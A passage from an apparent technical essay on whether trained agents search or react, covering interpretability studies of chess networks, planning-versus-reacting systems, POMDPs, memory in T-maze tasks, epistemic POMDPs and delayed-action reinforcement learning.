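Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. Cruz also reports evidence that it considers several sequences of moves. This comes closer to search, but considering several sequences is not the same as choosing between them by comparing where they lead. With 30 options at each turn, there are about 22 billion seven-move sequences, so a network with 15 layers cannot be working through them one by one, and any search it does must be very selective.

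### A correct answer that the network doesn't play

A network may also find the correct move by looking ahead and then output a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) switches off the contributions of later layers in the same Leela network to read out the move it would output after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, at least one intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

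They repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles, and the network seemed to be looking ahead. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved. Cutting the single attention weight again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases.

The correct solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the network had learned to prefer safety. They found a direction in its activations that corresponds to reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way near the end of the calculation. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way.

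On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but it failed 129 it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles for which no layer had previously found the answer, so the change did more than stop the final layers from overriding correct moves already found. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so making the network more aggressive would help with many of them anyway. The experiment supports the explanation based on safety, but doesn't show in detail how the final layers override the correct move.

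Nor are those layers a mistake in general. Reading out the move one layer early lowered the network's tournament rating from 2268 to 1670.

To check what the training target would have been, Sandmann and colleagues also ran Leela's tree search on the 8,648 puzzles. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search's exploration went to the correct move, so a network that imitated the search perfectly would have played it. They think such positions probably never occurred in training, and that the network carried over a preference for safe moves that was sensible in the positions it trained on.

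In 97 per cent of these cases, the network's own value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move it chose. A search one move deep could have used those values to reject the chosen move. The network evidently does not reliably make that comparison when it chooses a move.

### How candidate moves compete

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the network that Miłosz and colleagues later tried to improve. They approximated each of its layers with a replacement made of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features have a clear meaning, such as "an opposing rook defends along this row". They removed features and measured the effect on a move's probability and on later features, which let them trace a separate pathway for each candidate move.

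The main example is a position where White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and ranked a pawn capture slightly higher, at 35.8 per cent. Such errors are rare, since the network solves 99.9 per cent of mates in one.

A black rook on f7 defends g7 but not h7. When Lin and colleagues copied the rook-defence feature from g7 to h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 per cent. The network was evidently using information about whether Black could defend h7.

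Removing a less relevant feature had an even larger effect. This feature detects White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate. Without the feature, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6 per cent, about the same as when the pawn itself was removed from the board. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. A tree search would have found that the queen's move ended the game, whatever happened around g2. In this position, the network seems to have weighed patterns against each other.

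They also compared the pathways for the network's two most likely moves in many positions, using the 100 most influential features for each move. On average, the two moves shared about 13 of their 100 features, or 7 per cent of the features that appeared in either set. This overlap was only 1.6 per cent when one move was clearly more likely. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67 per cent on average, but those in the other pathway by only 1.8 per cent.

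Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. It fits a loose definition of search, in which a system evaluates several candidates and returns the best, but so does an image classifier that computes separate scores for "cat" and "dog". The network's design encourages separate pathways, because its output stage scores each move using only the squares where the move starts and ends. Evidence of search in a stronger sense would have to show that the network compares the positions that different lines lead to, and that it changes its move when an experimenter alters the result of one line.

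These findings roughly match the prediction in the forum post *clarifying mesa optimization* that current networks would contain a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities, instead of a clean tree search. They partly support both participants in the 2019 exchange. Strong chess networks do more than react to surface features, at least in difficult positions. But nobody has shown that they need an internal tree search to play as well as they do, or traced how look-ahead changes as networks get larger, which is what the two disagreed about.

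The commenter also cared about this because a system might have broad abilities without dividing neatly into an objective and a procedure that pursues it. Humans, for example, can plan without having one fixed goal. It would then be unclear what such a system was aiming for in unfamiliar situations, and the commenter thought that systems whose objectives shift might be more dangerous. Leela is a small example of this mixture, since its look-ahead can support a sacrifice while a preference for safety determines the move.

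### Learning when to plan

Another participant described watching a child do logic puzzles. With a new kind of puzzle, the child tried moves at random and backtracked. After some practice she recognized solutions earlier, sometimes at once, until the puzzles changed and she had to experiment again. The commenter who had defended heuristics agreed that someone who knows the rules can search by simulating moves, but pointed out that in most situations we don't have a model that good.

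Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, built an artificial system that switches between reacting and planning in this way. Its reactive policy consists of four neural networks trained to copy a planner on half the tasks. The planner has an exact model of each environment and can find good actions in any state, but planning takes time. With the default settings, a ten-step plan takes five time units to compute and ten to carry out. A separate policy, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses whether to react or to make a short, medium or long plan. Its inputs are the reactive policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and the same information from the last few decisions.

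In all five environments, the learned policy reached the goal at a lower average cost than any fixed strategy. The costs below count the time spent on both planning and acting:

| Environment | Learned choice | Always react | Best fixed plan length | Choices that were reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
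| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

The reactive policy did badly on its own because it had not learned to handle the unfamiliar half of the tasks. The novelty argument for states holds here, with two qualifications. These policies learned from only a few layouts, whereas the chess networks could generalize from hundreds of millions of positions. Engineers also supplied the planning program, so its success shows that planning was useful in new states, but not that training would produce a planner inside a network.

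The uncertainty signal was especially useful where mistakes had serious consequences. In the box-pushing task, a box pushed into the wrong corner cannot be recovered, and the average cost rose from 24.3 to 73.9 without information about the reactive policy's uncertainty. In the maze it rose only from 19.3 to 25.0, perhaps because the distance to the goal and the recent history also showed when the agent was making no progress.

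When planning required more resources, the system reacted more often, even in some unfamiliar states where its reactions were poor. It also reacted more often when actions had slightly random results, with the share of reactive choices rising from about 45 to 70 per cent. The system completes each plan without checking the state again, so random errors harm long plans most.

Labiosa and Hanna then let the reactive policy keep learning from the planner's actions. At first the system planned in unfamiliar states, and each plan provided training data for those states. As the reactive policy improved, the system planned less, and in all three environments tested it eventually stopped planning. Each experiment used a limited set of layouts, so practice could make all of them familiar. If new layouts kept arriving and the reactive policy did not generalize to them, planning would still be worthwhile.

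## When the agent cannot see the whole state

The chess networks received a full description of the board, but many agents observe only part of the state. A single camera frame shows where a car is but not how fast it is moving, a card player cannot see the other hands, and a command that has not yet taken effect may not be visible in the current observation. Two histories can therefore end in the same observation but require different actions. The reply to the novelty argument relied on merging routes that lead to the same state, and merging routes that only end in the same observation can lead to mistakes.

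### Observations and beliefs

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, has the same states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities as a Markov decision process, but the agent receives an observation instead of the state. After action a leads to state s′, the agent receives observation o with probability O(o | s′, a). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in an office building that sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. A robot with a *memoryless* policy, which chooses actions from the latest observation alone, does the same thing in every place that looks the same.

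Using the whole history avoids this problem, but the number of possible histories again grows exponentially. After t actions and t observations there are (|A||O|)^t of them, where |O| is the number of possible observations. With four actions and two observations, 20 steps allow 8^20 histories, or about 1.2 × 10^18, which is about a million times the number of action sequences. Training would reach almost none of the entries in a table with one entry per history.

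A *belief state* summarizes the history. It gives the probability b(s) of each hidden state s, given everything the agent has done and observed. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a) Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b) = O(o | s′, a) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each next state s′ after the action, based on the old belief. Multiplying by O(o | s′, a) gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. The denominator is the numerator summed over all s′, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

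Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four cells with the goal in the third. The robot can tell whether it is at the goal, but the other three cells look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end of the corridor stays where it is. At first the robot is equally likely to be in any cell except the goal. It moves east twice without seeing the goal:

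| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Goal | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After the first move, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After seeing no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After the second move and no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The robot is now probably past the goal. Going west would reach it with probability 0.68, and going east with probability 0.22. The robot had the same observation at the start, but the two directions were equally good then.

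The agent's belief contains all the information that its history provides about the current state. The belief can therefore be treated as a state, and the results for Markov decision processes apply to it. If two histories produce the same belief, the same later actions lead to the same probabilities of future outcomes, and some policy that depends only on the belief is optimal. In this sense the reply still holds, with beliefs in place of states. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and in some tasks nearly every history produces a different one, so few histories merge.

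Updating a belief does not compare actions, so it is not search. An agent can also act without tracking beliefs if an engineer computes a *policy tree* in advance, with an action at each node and a branch for each observation that might follow. Following the branches takes almost no computation, but storing the tree takes a lot of memory. With two possible observations at each step and 20 steps, the tree has about a million nodes.

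### One bit in a T-maze

An agent rarely needs to distinguish all its histories. A standard test of memory is the T-maze, which *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) credits to Bakker (2001). The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a sign shows whether the reward is up or down from the junction at the other end. The two cases are equally likely, and the agent cannot see the sign after leaving the first cell.

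Suppose a memoryless policy turns up at the junction with probability p. It finds the reward with probability

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

The success rate is 50 per cent for every p and every corridor length. A policy that stores one bit, recording which way the sign pointed, succeeds every time.

If each of 100 corridor cells also has a lamp that is randomly on or off, there are 2^101 possible sequences of observations, about 2.5 × 10^30, and an agent will practically never meet the same one twice. The one-bit policy still succeeds every time because it sorts these histories into two groups, and the same turn is correct for every history in a group. The cell and the bit together form an *augmented state*, which is the original state plus whatever facts about the past the agent needs. The policy can be stored as a table of about 200 augmented states.

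The size of a policy depends on how many histories the agent must distinguish, which can be far fewer than the number that exist. An agent can always merge two histories that lead to the same belief. It can often merge more, because the same actions may be best under different beliefs.

Sometimes an agent must distinguish an enormous number of histories. If the junction had a keypad lock that opened only when the agent entered the settings of all 100 lamps in order, the agent would have to distinguish 2^100 lamp sequences. A table with a row for each sequence would be too large to store, but the agent could open the lock with 100 bits of memory and the rule "enter what you saw". Having to distinguish this many histories doesn't mean that the agent needs to search.

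A task that needs little memory can still be hard to learn. A network that updates a running memory at each step must learn that the sign matters, even though the consequences come much later. *Memo* (2025) suggests that this is especially hard for purely recurrent networks in a corridor of, say, 10,000 steps, because the training signal has to pass back through all of them.

In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) separate two difficulties that long tasks tend to combine. The memory length of a policy is how far back it must look to choose its action. The credit assignment length is how many steps pass before a better action starts to produce more reward than a worse one. They also prove that some optimal policy needs to look back no further than predicting the next reward and observation requires. In a Markov decision process that is one step, which gives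 the familiar result that memory is unnecessary.

In the "passive" T-maze, the agent sees the sign at the start and must remember it, but receives immediate feedback on its progress along the corridor. Transformers learned to use a sign seen 1,500 steps earlier. In the "active" version, the agent must first go and read the sign, and is rewarded for this only at the junction. Transformers were no better than the LSTM, an older recurrent design, at learning which early actions had led to the reward.

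An agent may also need to replace what it has stored. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with a chain of T-mazes in which new signs make old ones obsolete. *ALER* (2026) reports results for chains of five corridors of random length. A memoryless network never succeeded, an LSTM always did, and one transformer succeeded only 4 per cent of the time, even though its memory had room for the necessary bit.

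### When randomizing helps

In the T-maze, a memoryless policy could do no better than chance. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed that such a policy can do much worse. Their example has two states that look identical, but action A is correct in one and action B in the other. The correct action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is.

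A policy that always chooses A is right at most once, after which it is wrong forever. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the total rewards are:

| Policy | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Best policy that sees the state | 10 |
| Always A, or always B | −8 at best |
| Choose A or B by a fair coin toss | 0 |
| Alternate between A and B | 8 at worst |

All these figures scale with R, so failing to distinguish just two states can reduce the agent's return by any amount. Choosing actions by coin toss can beat every deterministic memoryless policy by any amount and still fall any amount short of a policy that sees the state. An agent that alternates between the two actions makes at most one mistake, but it has to remember its last action or know whether the time step is odd or even.

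Randomizing helps here because the agent keeps meeting the same observation and sometimes needs a different action. In the T-maze it reaches the junction only once, so randomizing there gains nothing. A comment on the forum post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* compares the two-state example to the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from decision theory. A driver's route has two identical exits, and at each one the driver cannot remember whether it is the first. With the usual payoffs, leaving at the first exit earns 0, leaving at the second earns 4, and driving past both earns 1. A driver who makes the same choice at every exit therefore earns at most 1, but one who drives on with probability 2/3 at each exit earns 4/3 on average.

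In *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, Williams and Singh (1998) found similar benefits in less artificial problems. In one, a policy assigned incoming jobs to three servers, each specialized in one type of job. The policy could see the type of the waiting job but not how full the queues were. Always choosing the specialized server placed only 87 per cent of jobs, because some queues filled up. A learned policy that sometimes chose another server placed 95 per cent. In a small grid world, randomizing raised the average reward per step from 0.024 to 0.047, but a method with memory had reached 0.12.

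A memoryless policy can also use external memory. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling give the agent extra actions that set or clear bits, and include those bits in its next observation. They compare this to tying a string around a finger. In one example, a cart travels back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point but cannot see whether it is loaded. One external bit is enough to solve the task. The policy still maps its current input to an action, but that input now includes whether the cart is loaded. A language model's transcript can also serve as external memory.

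### How hard the general problem is

In the worst case, hidden information makes sequential decisions very hard. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, review the main results:

- Finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, even if the agent knows all the probabilities. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Getting within a fixed distance of the optimum is also PSPACE-hard.
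- Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard.
- With an infinite discounted horizon, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy achieves a given value.
- Some problems have no optimal policy with a short description, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Hidden state can be just as bad for learning. The earlier lock had 20 positions and four actions at each, and a systematic learner could open it quickly because it saw after every move whether it had gone forward. If the lock instead shows nothing until the end of an attempt, and opens only if all 20 moves were correct, each attempt tests a single sequence and the learner needs about 550 billion attempts on average. The number of attempts is again proportional to |A|^H, though the solution is still only a list of 20 moves.

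These results rule out a general guarantee like the one backward induction gives when the state is visible, unless we make further assumptions about what is hidden. They don't favour internal search over stored reactions, because a network that plans while it acts faces the same hard problem, usually with much less time than was available in training.

### When a short memory is enough

One useful assumption is that the recent past reveals the state. For example, two camera frames show a car's velocity as well as its position. In *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022) call a task *m-step decodable* if the last m observations and the actions between them determine the hidden state. An agent can treat this window as a "megastate", which turns the task back into an ordinary Markov decision process. There are at most |O|^m |A|^(m−1) megastates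 at each time step. With ten possible observations, four actions and m = 2, the limit is 400 per step, whether the task lasts 20 steps or 2,000.

Efroni and colleagues prove that the number of episodes sufficient for learning grows as (|O||A|)^m, multiplied by a polynomial in H. Some tasks need at least on the order of |A|^m episodes, so the worst case is still exponential, but in the window length m instead of the horizon H. They also study inputs, such as camera images, that have so many possible values that nearly every observation is new. Given a suitable class of functions for generalizing between observations, the bound no longer depends on |O|.

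The window has to be long enough, as the two-frame robot policies showed when they lost track of a pause.

Golowich and colleagues make a weaker assumption, which is that each observation is at least somewhat informative. Take any two beliefs b and b′, and compare the probabilities they predict for the next observation. A task is *γ-observable* if

‖O^⊤b − O^⊤b′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences and O is the table of observation probabilities. (This γ is not the discount factor.) A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = ½. No single reading settles where the agent is, but readings accumulate.

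Suppose the agent keeps only the last t steps of its history and computes its belief from them, starting with all S states equally likely. The expected distance between the resulting belief and the one based on the full history is at most (1 − γ⁴)^t S. With 100 states, this bound falls below 0.1 at seven steps if γ = 0.9, and at 108 steps if γ = ½. A shorter window may work, since this is only an upper bound.

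The window needs to grow only with the logarithm of the horizon. For a fixed γ, planning a near-optimal policy therefore takes *quasipolynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Golowich and colleagues also show that, under a standard conjecture about computation, no algorithm can do substantially better.

Old information can also become irrelevant because the world keeps changing. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, assume that every action can lead from any state to any other with at least some fixed positive probability, and that every observation has at least some fixed positive probability in every state. Under these assumptions, the loss from using only a window of recent history shrinks geometrically as the window gets longer. However, the amount of data their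 guarantee requires still grows exponentially with the window's length.

The T-maze meets none of these conditions with a short window. The corridor looks the same whichever way the sign pointed, so γ is zero, and the reward never moves to the other side. The window must reach back to the sign, and a learner that treats every possible window as a separate case has exponentially many cases, even though it only needs to remember one bit, the direction of the sign.

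Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, replace the window with a running average of the observations:

z_t = λ z_{t−1} + (1 − λ) y_t

Here y_t is the latest observation, written as a list of numbers, and λ controls how slowly old observations fade. After 20 more steps, the sign's weight in the average is about 0.018 if λ = 0.95, but less than one in a million if λ = ½. Learning from the average provably has no advantage over windows when λ is below ½, but can need far less data when λ is larger, as in the T-maze. In experiments, an agent using the average handled much longer corridors than one using a window of observations. A long memory therefore doesn't have to require a lot of data if the agent keeps a suitable summary, which the designer or the training process has to find.

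### How limited training hides part of the state

In the cases so far, the agent's sensors miss part of the state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that a similar problem arises when the agent can see the whole state but has not learned what it means.

In one thought experiment, a robotic zookeeper has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on the map. In a new zoo, it might misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, although peeking was the worse strategy in every zoo it trained in.

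The task is fully observed because the map contains all the information the robot needs. But a robot that cannot interpret the map is in much the same position as one without a map.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to guess which of ten categories it belongs to. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent gets a reward of −1 and guesses again from the same picture, up to 20 times. The researchers trained DQN on 10,000 pictures and then tested it on new ones.

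If DQN's first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until time ran out, because it treated the picture as the state and the picture had not changed. Two variants behaved the same as DQN on the training pictures but did better on new ones. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked down a classifier's ranking, never repeating a guess.

Suppose the agent considers four categories possible for a certain picture, with probabilities of 81, 9, 9 and 1 per cent. If it always guesses the most likely category, it makes 0.19 × 20 = 3.8 wrong guesses on average. If it remembers which guesses have failed and tries the categories in order of probability, it makes 0.3. The best memoryless policy randomizes. Ghosh and colleagues show that, without a time limit or discounting, it should choose each category in proportion to the square root of its probability. In this example,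 that means choosing the most likely category 56 per cent of the time, which leads to about 1.5 wrong guesses per picture.

### The epistemic POMDP

The general construction treats the agent's ignorance as a hidden part of the state. Let D be the training data. Many worlds may be consistent with D, and the agent's prior beliefs together with D give each world M a probability P(M | D). In the *epistemic POMDP*, each episode begins with a world M drawn from this distribution. The full state is the pair (M, s). The agent sees all of s but never sees M, which stays fixed until the episode ends.

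Let J_M(π) be the expected reward of policy π in world M. The central proposition states that a policy's expected reward at test time equals its expected reward in the epistemic POMDP:

J_epistemic(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

An episode of the epistemic POMDP draws M from P(M | D) and then runs π in M, so its expected reward is the average of J_M(π) under that distribution. At test time the agent faces one true world, but given the training data, the probability that this world is M is also P(M | D), so the expected test-time reward is the same average.

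The result assumes that the prior gives the correct probability of each world. It also concerns average performance across the worlds consistent with the training data, so a policy that is best on average may still do badly in the actual world.

Everything about POMDPs now carries over to a fully observed task with limited training. The best policy in general depends on the history, and the best memoryless policy may have to randomize. Ghosh and colleagues also give examples in which plausible shortcuts fail:

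- **Following the policy that is probably optimal.** Suppose a certain action earns 1 per step in 99 per cent of the possible worlds and loses 200 in the rest. Always taking it is optimal with probability 0.99, but it loses about 1 per step on average. Acting at random between this action and a harmless one loses half as much.
- **Choosing among the actions that are best in some world.** Suppose two worlds are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first world and loses 2 in the second, and another does the reverse. A third action always earns 0. The third is never the best in either world, yet it is the best choice for a memoryless agent that does not know which world it is in. Peeking is a choice of this kind.
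- **Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere.** Suppose the goal lies either at the end of ten left turns or at the end of ten right turns. A memoryless agent should toss a coin once and then keep turning the same way, which it can do because it sees its position. It is right half the time. If it also makes a random wrong turn one time in ten at each later junction, its chance falls to about 19 per cent.

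### Results on unfamiliar game levels

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale using Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. They chose four games in which earlier work had found a large gap between training and test scores. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full range.

The LEEP method trains four policies, each on a different random selection of the training levels. Differences between the policies indicate where the training levels leave the right action unclear. A penalty keeps each policy close to a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours.

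LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels in three of the four games. In the fourth, it matched PPO's score and varied less between training runs. When PPO was trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, its score on new levels fell as training went on, until it scored worse than a random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. Training four policies without the penalty helped less than LEEP, so part of LEEP's benefit came from the penalty.

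These results support hedging between actions in unfamiliar situations. They don't test the more powerful strategy of learning from failures during the episode, because LEEP's policies are memoryless. The evidence for that strategy comes from the guessing game, where the researchers wrote the elimination rule by hand, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training would produce one.

### Failed attempts as information

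The epistemic POMDP weakens the reply to the novelty argument in new situations. Where training has settled what each action does, actions have the same effects in every world that remains possible, so the hidden M doesn't affect the choice and a state-conditioned policy is enough. In an unfamiliar state, the effects may differ between those worlds, and what has already happened in the episode can show which world is the real one. The best action may then depend on how the agent reached the state, even though the true world is Markov. For example, an agent that has already tried "coat" and failed should not respond to the picture as it did at first.

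Repeating a wrong guess in the guessing game is useless because the answer never changes, whereas a move in the slippery corridor failed only by chance, so the right response was to try it again. An agent in a new place may not know which kind of failure it has met.

Suppose a robot's moves fail by chance one time in ten, and one passage in 100 is blocked by a sheet of glass it cannot see. After one failed move, the probability of glass ahead is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9 per cent. After two failures it is 50 per cent, and after three it is 91 per cent. A memoryless policy that keeps pushing forward will push against the glass forever. If a detour is available, the robot needs only a counter of consecutive failures and a rule to turn back when the counter reaches three. The counter takes four values, 0 to 3, so adding it to the state lets a table with four times as many entries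 hold this rule.

So the agent has to adapt, but it does not need to search. Neither the counter nor the elimination policy compares possible futures. The elimination policy ranks the categories with a classifier and crosses off failed guesses, without simulating what would happen after each guess.

Adapting can become more demanding because the robot should remember which passage was blocked after it turns back. With k passages, there may be 2^k combinations of open and blocked passages to distinguish. A general rule, such as avoiding passages where the robot has failed three times, can handle many of these combinations without a separate entry for each. Finding a good detour through an unfamiliar building is harder, and comparing routes before moving may well help there.

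## Delays, and rules that depend on the past

Suppose a van is about to cross 300 kilometres of desert with enough fuel for 250. If it passes the last petrol station without filling up, it will run out of fuel hours later. The driver can foresee this at the station because the van's position and fuel level are both part of the current state. One entry in a table, "at the last station with less than 300 kilometres of fuel, fill up", prevents the breakdown. Backward induction finds this entry by working back from the breakdown to the station, one step at a time.

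The same goes for moves an agent cannot take back. A careless pawn move may lose a chess game 40 moves later, but the player can see the pawn on the board the whole time. An agent doesn't need to remember its route just because consequences come late, so the reply to the novelty argument holds. The right action may still be hard to work out, as the longer checkmates were for Leela's network.

When a command takes effect only after several more steps, or a rule refers to what the agent did earlier, what the agent sees is no longer a full state. Adding facts about the past restores a full state. How well the reply then holds depends on how many combinations of those facts there are.

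### Commands that take effect late

Suppose the robot on the ten-by-ten grid receives its commands over a slow link, so each command takes effect ten moves after the controller sends it. The controller sees the robot's current cell but has to choose a move for a cell the robot hasn't reached yet. That cell depends on the ten commands already on their way.

With an *execution delay* of m steps, the augmented state is the current state together with the queue of m pending actions:

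x_t = (s_t, a_{t−m}, …, a_{t−1})

Each action here is labeled with the time at which the agent chose it. With |S| states, |A| actions and a delay of m steps, there are |S||A|^m augmented states. For 100 cells, four actions and a delay of ten steps, that is 100 × 4^10, or about 10^8.

The number of augmented states also grows exponentially, but with the delay rather than the horizon. A task of 100 moves and a task of 10,000 moves have the same 10^8 augmented states. As the delay approaches the length of the task, the agent chooses more of its actions before seeing the result of any, until it is nearly following a fixed plan.

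Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, studied how the larger state space affects policy iteration, a method that repeatedly evaluates a policy and then improves it. They proved a lower bound on the number of rounds that grows in proportion to |S||A|^m, and an upper bound that is larger only by a factor of |A| and some logarithmic terms. The lower bound comes from a more general result that does not use the special structure of delays, so a method that exploits this structure might do much better.

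A delay can also lower the best reward that any agent could get. In an example from the same paper, the world has two states and switches between them with probability p at every step, whatever the agent does. The agent earns 1 whenever its action matches the state at the moment of execution. The best it can do is bet on the likelier state. For p of at least one half, it then wins with probability

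(1 + (2p − 1)^m) / 2

If p is 0.9, this is 90 per cent with a delay of one step, 66 per cent with five steps and 55 per cent with ten. The agent could not raise these figures with any amount of memory or computation.

Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a longer delay never increases the best attainable reward. An agent with a short delay can imitate one with a long delay by ignoring its latest observations, just as a closed-loop policy can copy a fixed plan. In a deterministic world, a delay does not reduce reward once the agent's first commands have arrived, because the agent can work out exactly which state the pending actions will lead to. These results also apply to agents that see the state late instead of acting late, since the two problems are equivalent.

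### Simulating the pending actions

Derman and colleagues' algorithm, Delayed-Q, avoids storing an entry for every augmented state. It learns a model f that predicts the next state from a state and an action. Before each decision, it applies f to the pending actions in order:

ŝ_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_{t−m}), …, ŝ_{t+m} = f(ŝ_{t+m−1}, a_{t−1})

It then chooses the action it would choose in ŝ_{t+m} if there were no delay. On the grid, this takes 400 predictions and 400 action values, one of each for each pair of cell and action, instead of values for 10^8 augmented states.

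Delayed-Q predicts a single future without comparing plans, because the pending actions are already fixed. Its model therefore doesn't need to include rewards. A network that did the same thing internally would be looking ahead without searching.

Derman and colleagues compared Delayed-Q with two other learners, one that ignored the delay and one that received the augmented state. The tests included mazes, two physical control tasks and eight Atari games, with delays of up to 25 steps. Delayed-Q did best in 39 of 42 experiments. In the mazes, the training it needed grew linearly with the delay, while the augmented-state learner needed exponentially more, until its table no longer fitted in memory.

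In the Atari experiments, the researchers used the game simulator itself to make predictions because they had no learned model that could predict game screens. The results therefore show how useful a good prediction is, but not that an agent can learn to make one. The researchers did use a learned model for a noisy version of a task in which a cart balances a pole, and they estimate that a better model could raise the reward on that task by 20 to 30 per cent.

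On the pole task, the learner with the augmented state was a neural network that received the whole queue, so it could in principle have learned to simulate the queue internally. It performed moderately well with delays of up to 15 steps but failed with longer ones, so a network doesn't necessarily learn to look ahead just because that would help.

A different kind of training can make the queue easier to use. Liotet first trained an expert without any delay, then trained a second network to copy what the expert would do in the true current state. The second network received only the last observed state and the pending actions. On simulated robots with a delay of five steps, this outperformed all the alternatives tested. The network had no separate model and produced its action in one pass. A table needs |S||A|^m entries, but a network that generalizes between queues needs far fewer separate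 reactions.

Valensi, Derman and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay*, let the delay vary at random. Their agent also simulates the pending actions, but it then runs a tree search from the predicted state. On Atari games it beat both Delayed-Q and EfficientZero, the program it was based on, which searches but does not account for delay. The comparison with EfficientZero shows that simulating the pending actions helps. The comparison with Delayed-Q is weaker evidence that search helps, because the two programs differ in many other ways.

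Predicting a single state can fail badly when the environment is highly random. Derman and colleagues describe a walker that starts in the centre and tends to keep drifting in its initial direction. After a long delay it is probably far out on one side, but a single forecast may put it in the middle, where it almost never is. A belief state would work better, but even that may contain little information. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) gives the example of a state that records whether a running count is odd or even. If one random observation is missing, the agent may have no idea which it is, however many others have arrived.

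### Whether the agent needs the queue

Derman and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to make the queue unnecessary. For any policy that uses the whole history, there is a policy that uses only the last observed state and the time step, and that gives the same joint probabilities for the state the agent saw when choosing an action and the action itself, which is executed m steps later. The construction resembles that of the Derman–Strauch theorem, which is by a different Derman. They conclude that time-dependent Markov policies are enough to reach the maximum reward.

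That conclusion is too strong for a world with chance in it. The reward depends on the state in which an action is executed, and the theorem does not preserve how that state and the action go together. A small game with a delay of one step shows the problem:

1. The agent sees a coin and calls heads or tails.
2. The coin turns over with probability 0.1. The agent sees the result and makes a second call.
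3. The first call takes effect. It earns 1 if it matches the coin, and the coin is then set to the face that the agent called.
4. The second call takes effect and earns 1 if it matches the coin.

An agent that remembers its first call should name the face it sees and then repeat that call. The first call is right with probability 0.9 and the second is always right, for a total of 1.9. An agent that knows only the face showing and the time step can do no better than name that face both times, for a total of 1.8. The 0.1 difference comes from the cases where the coin turned over and the agent does not remember its first call.

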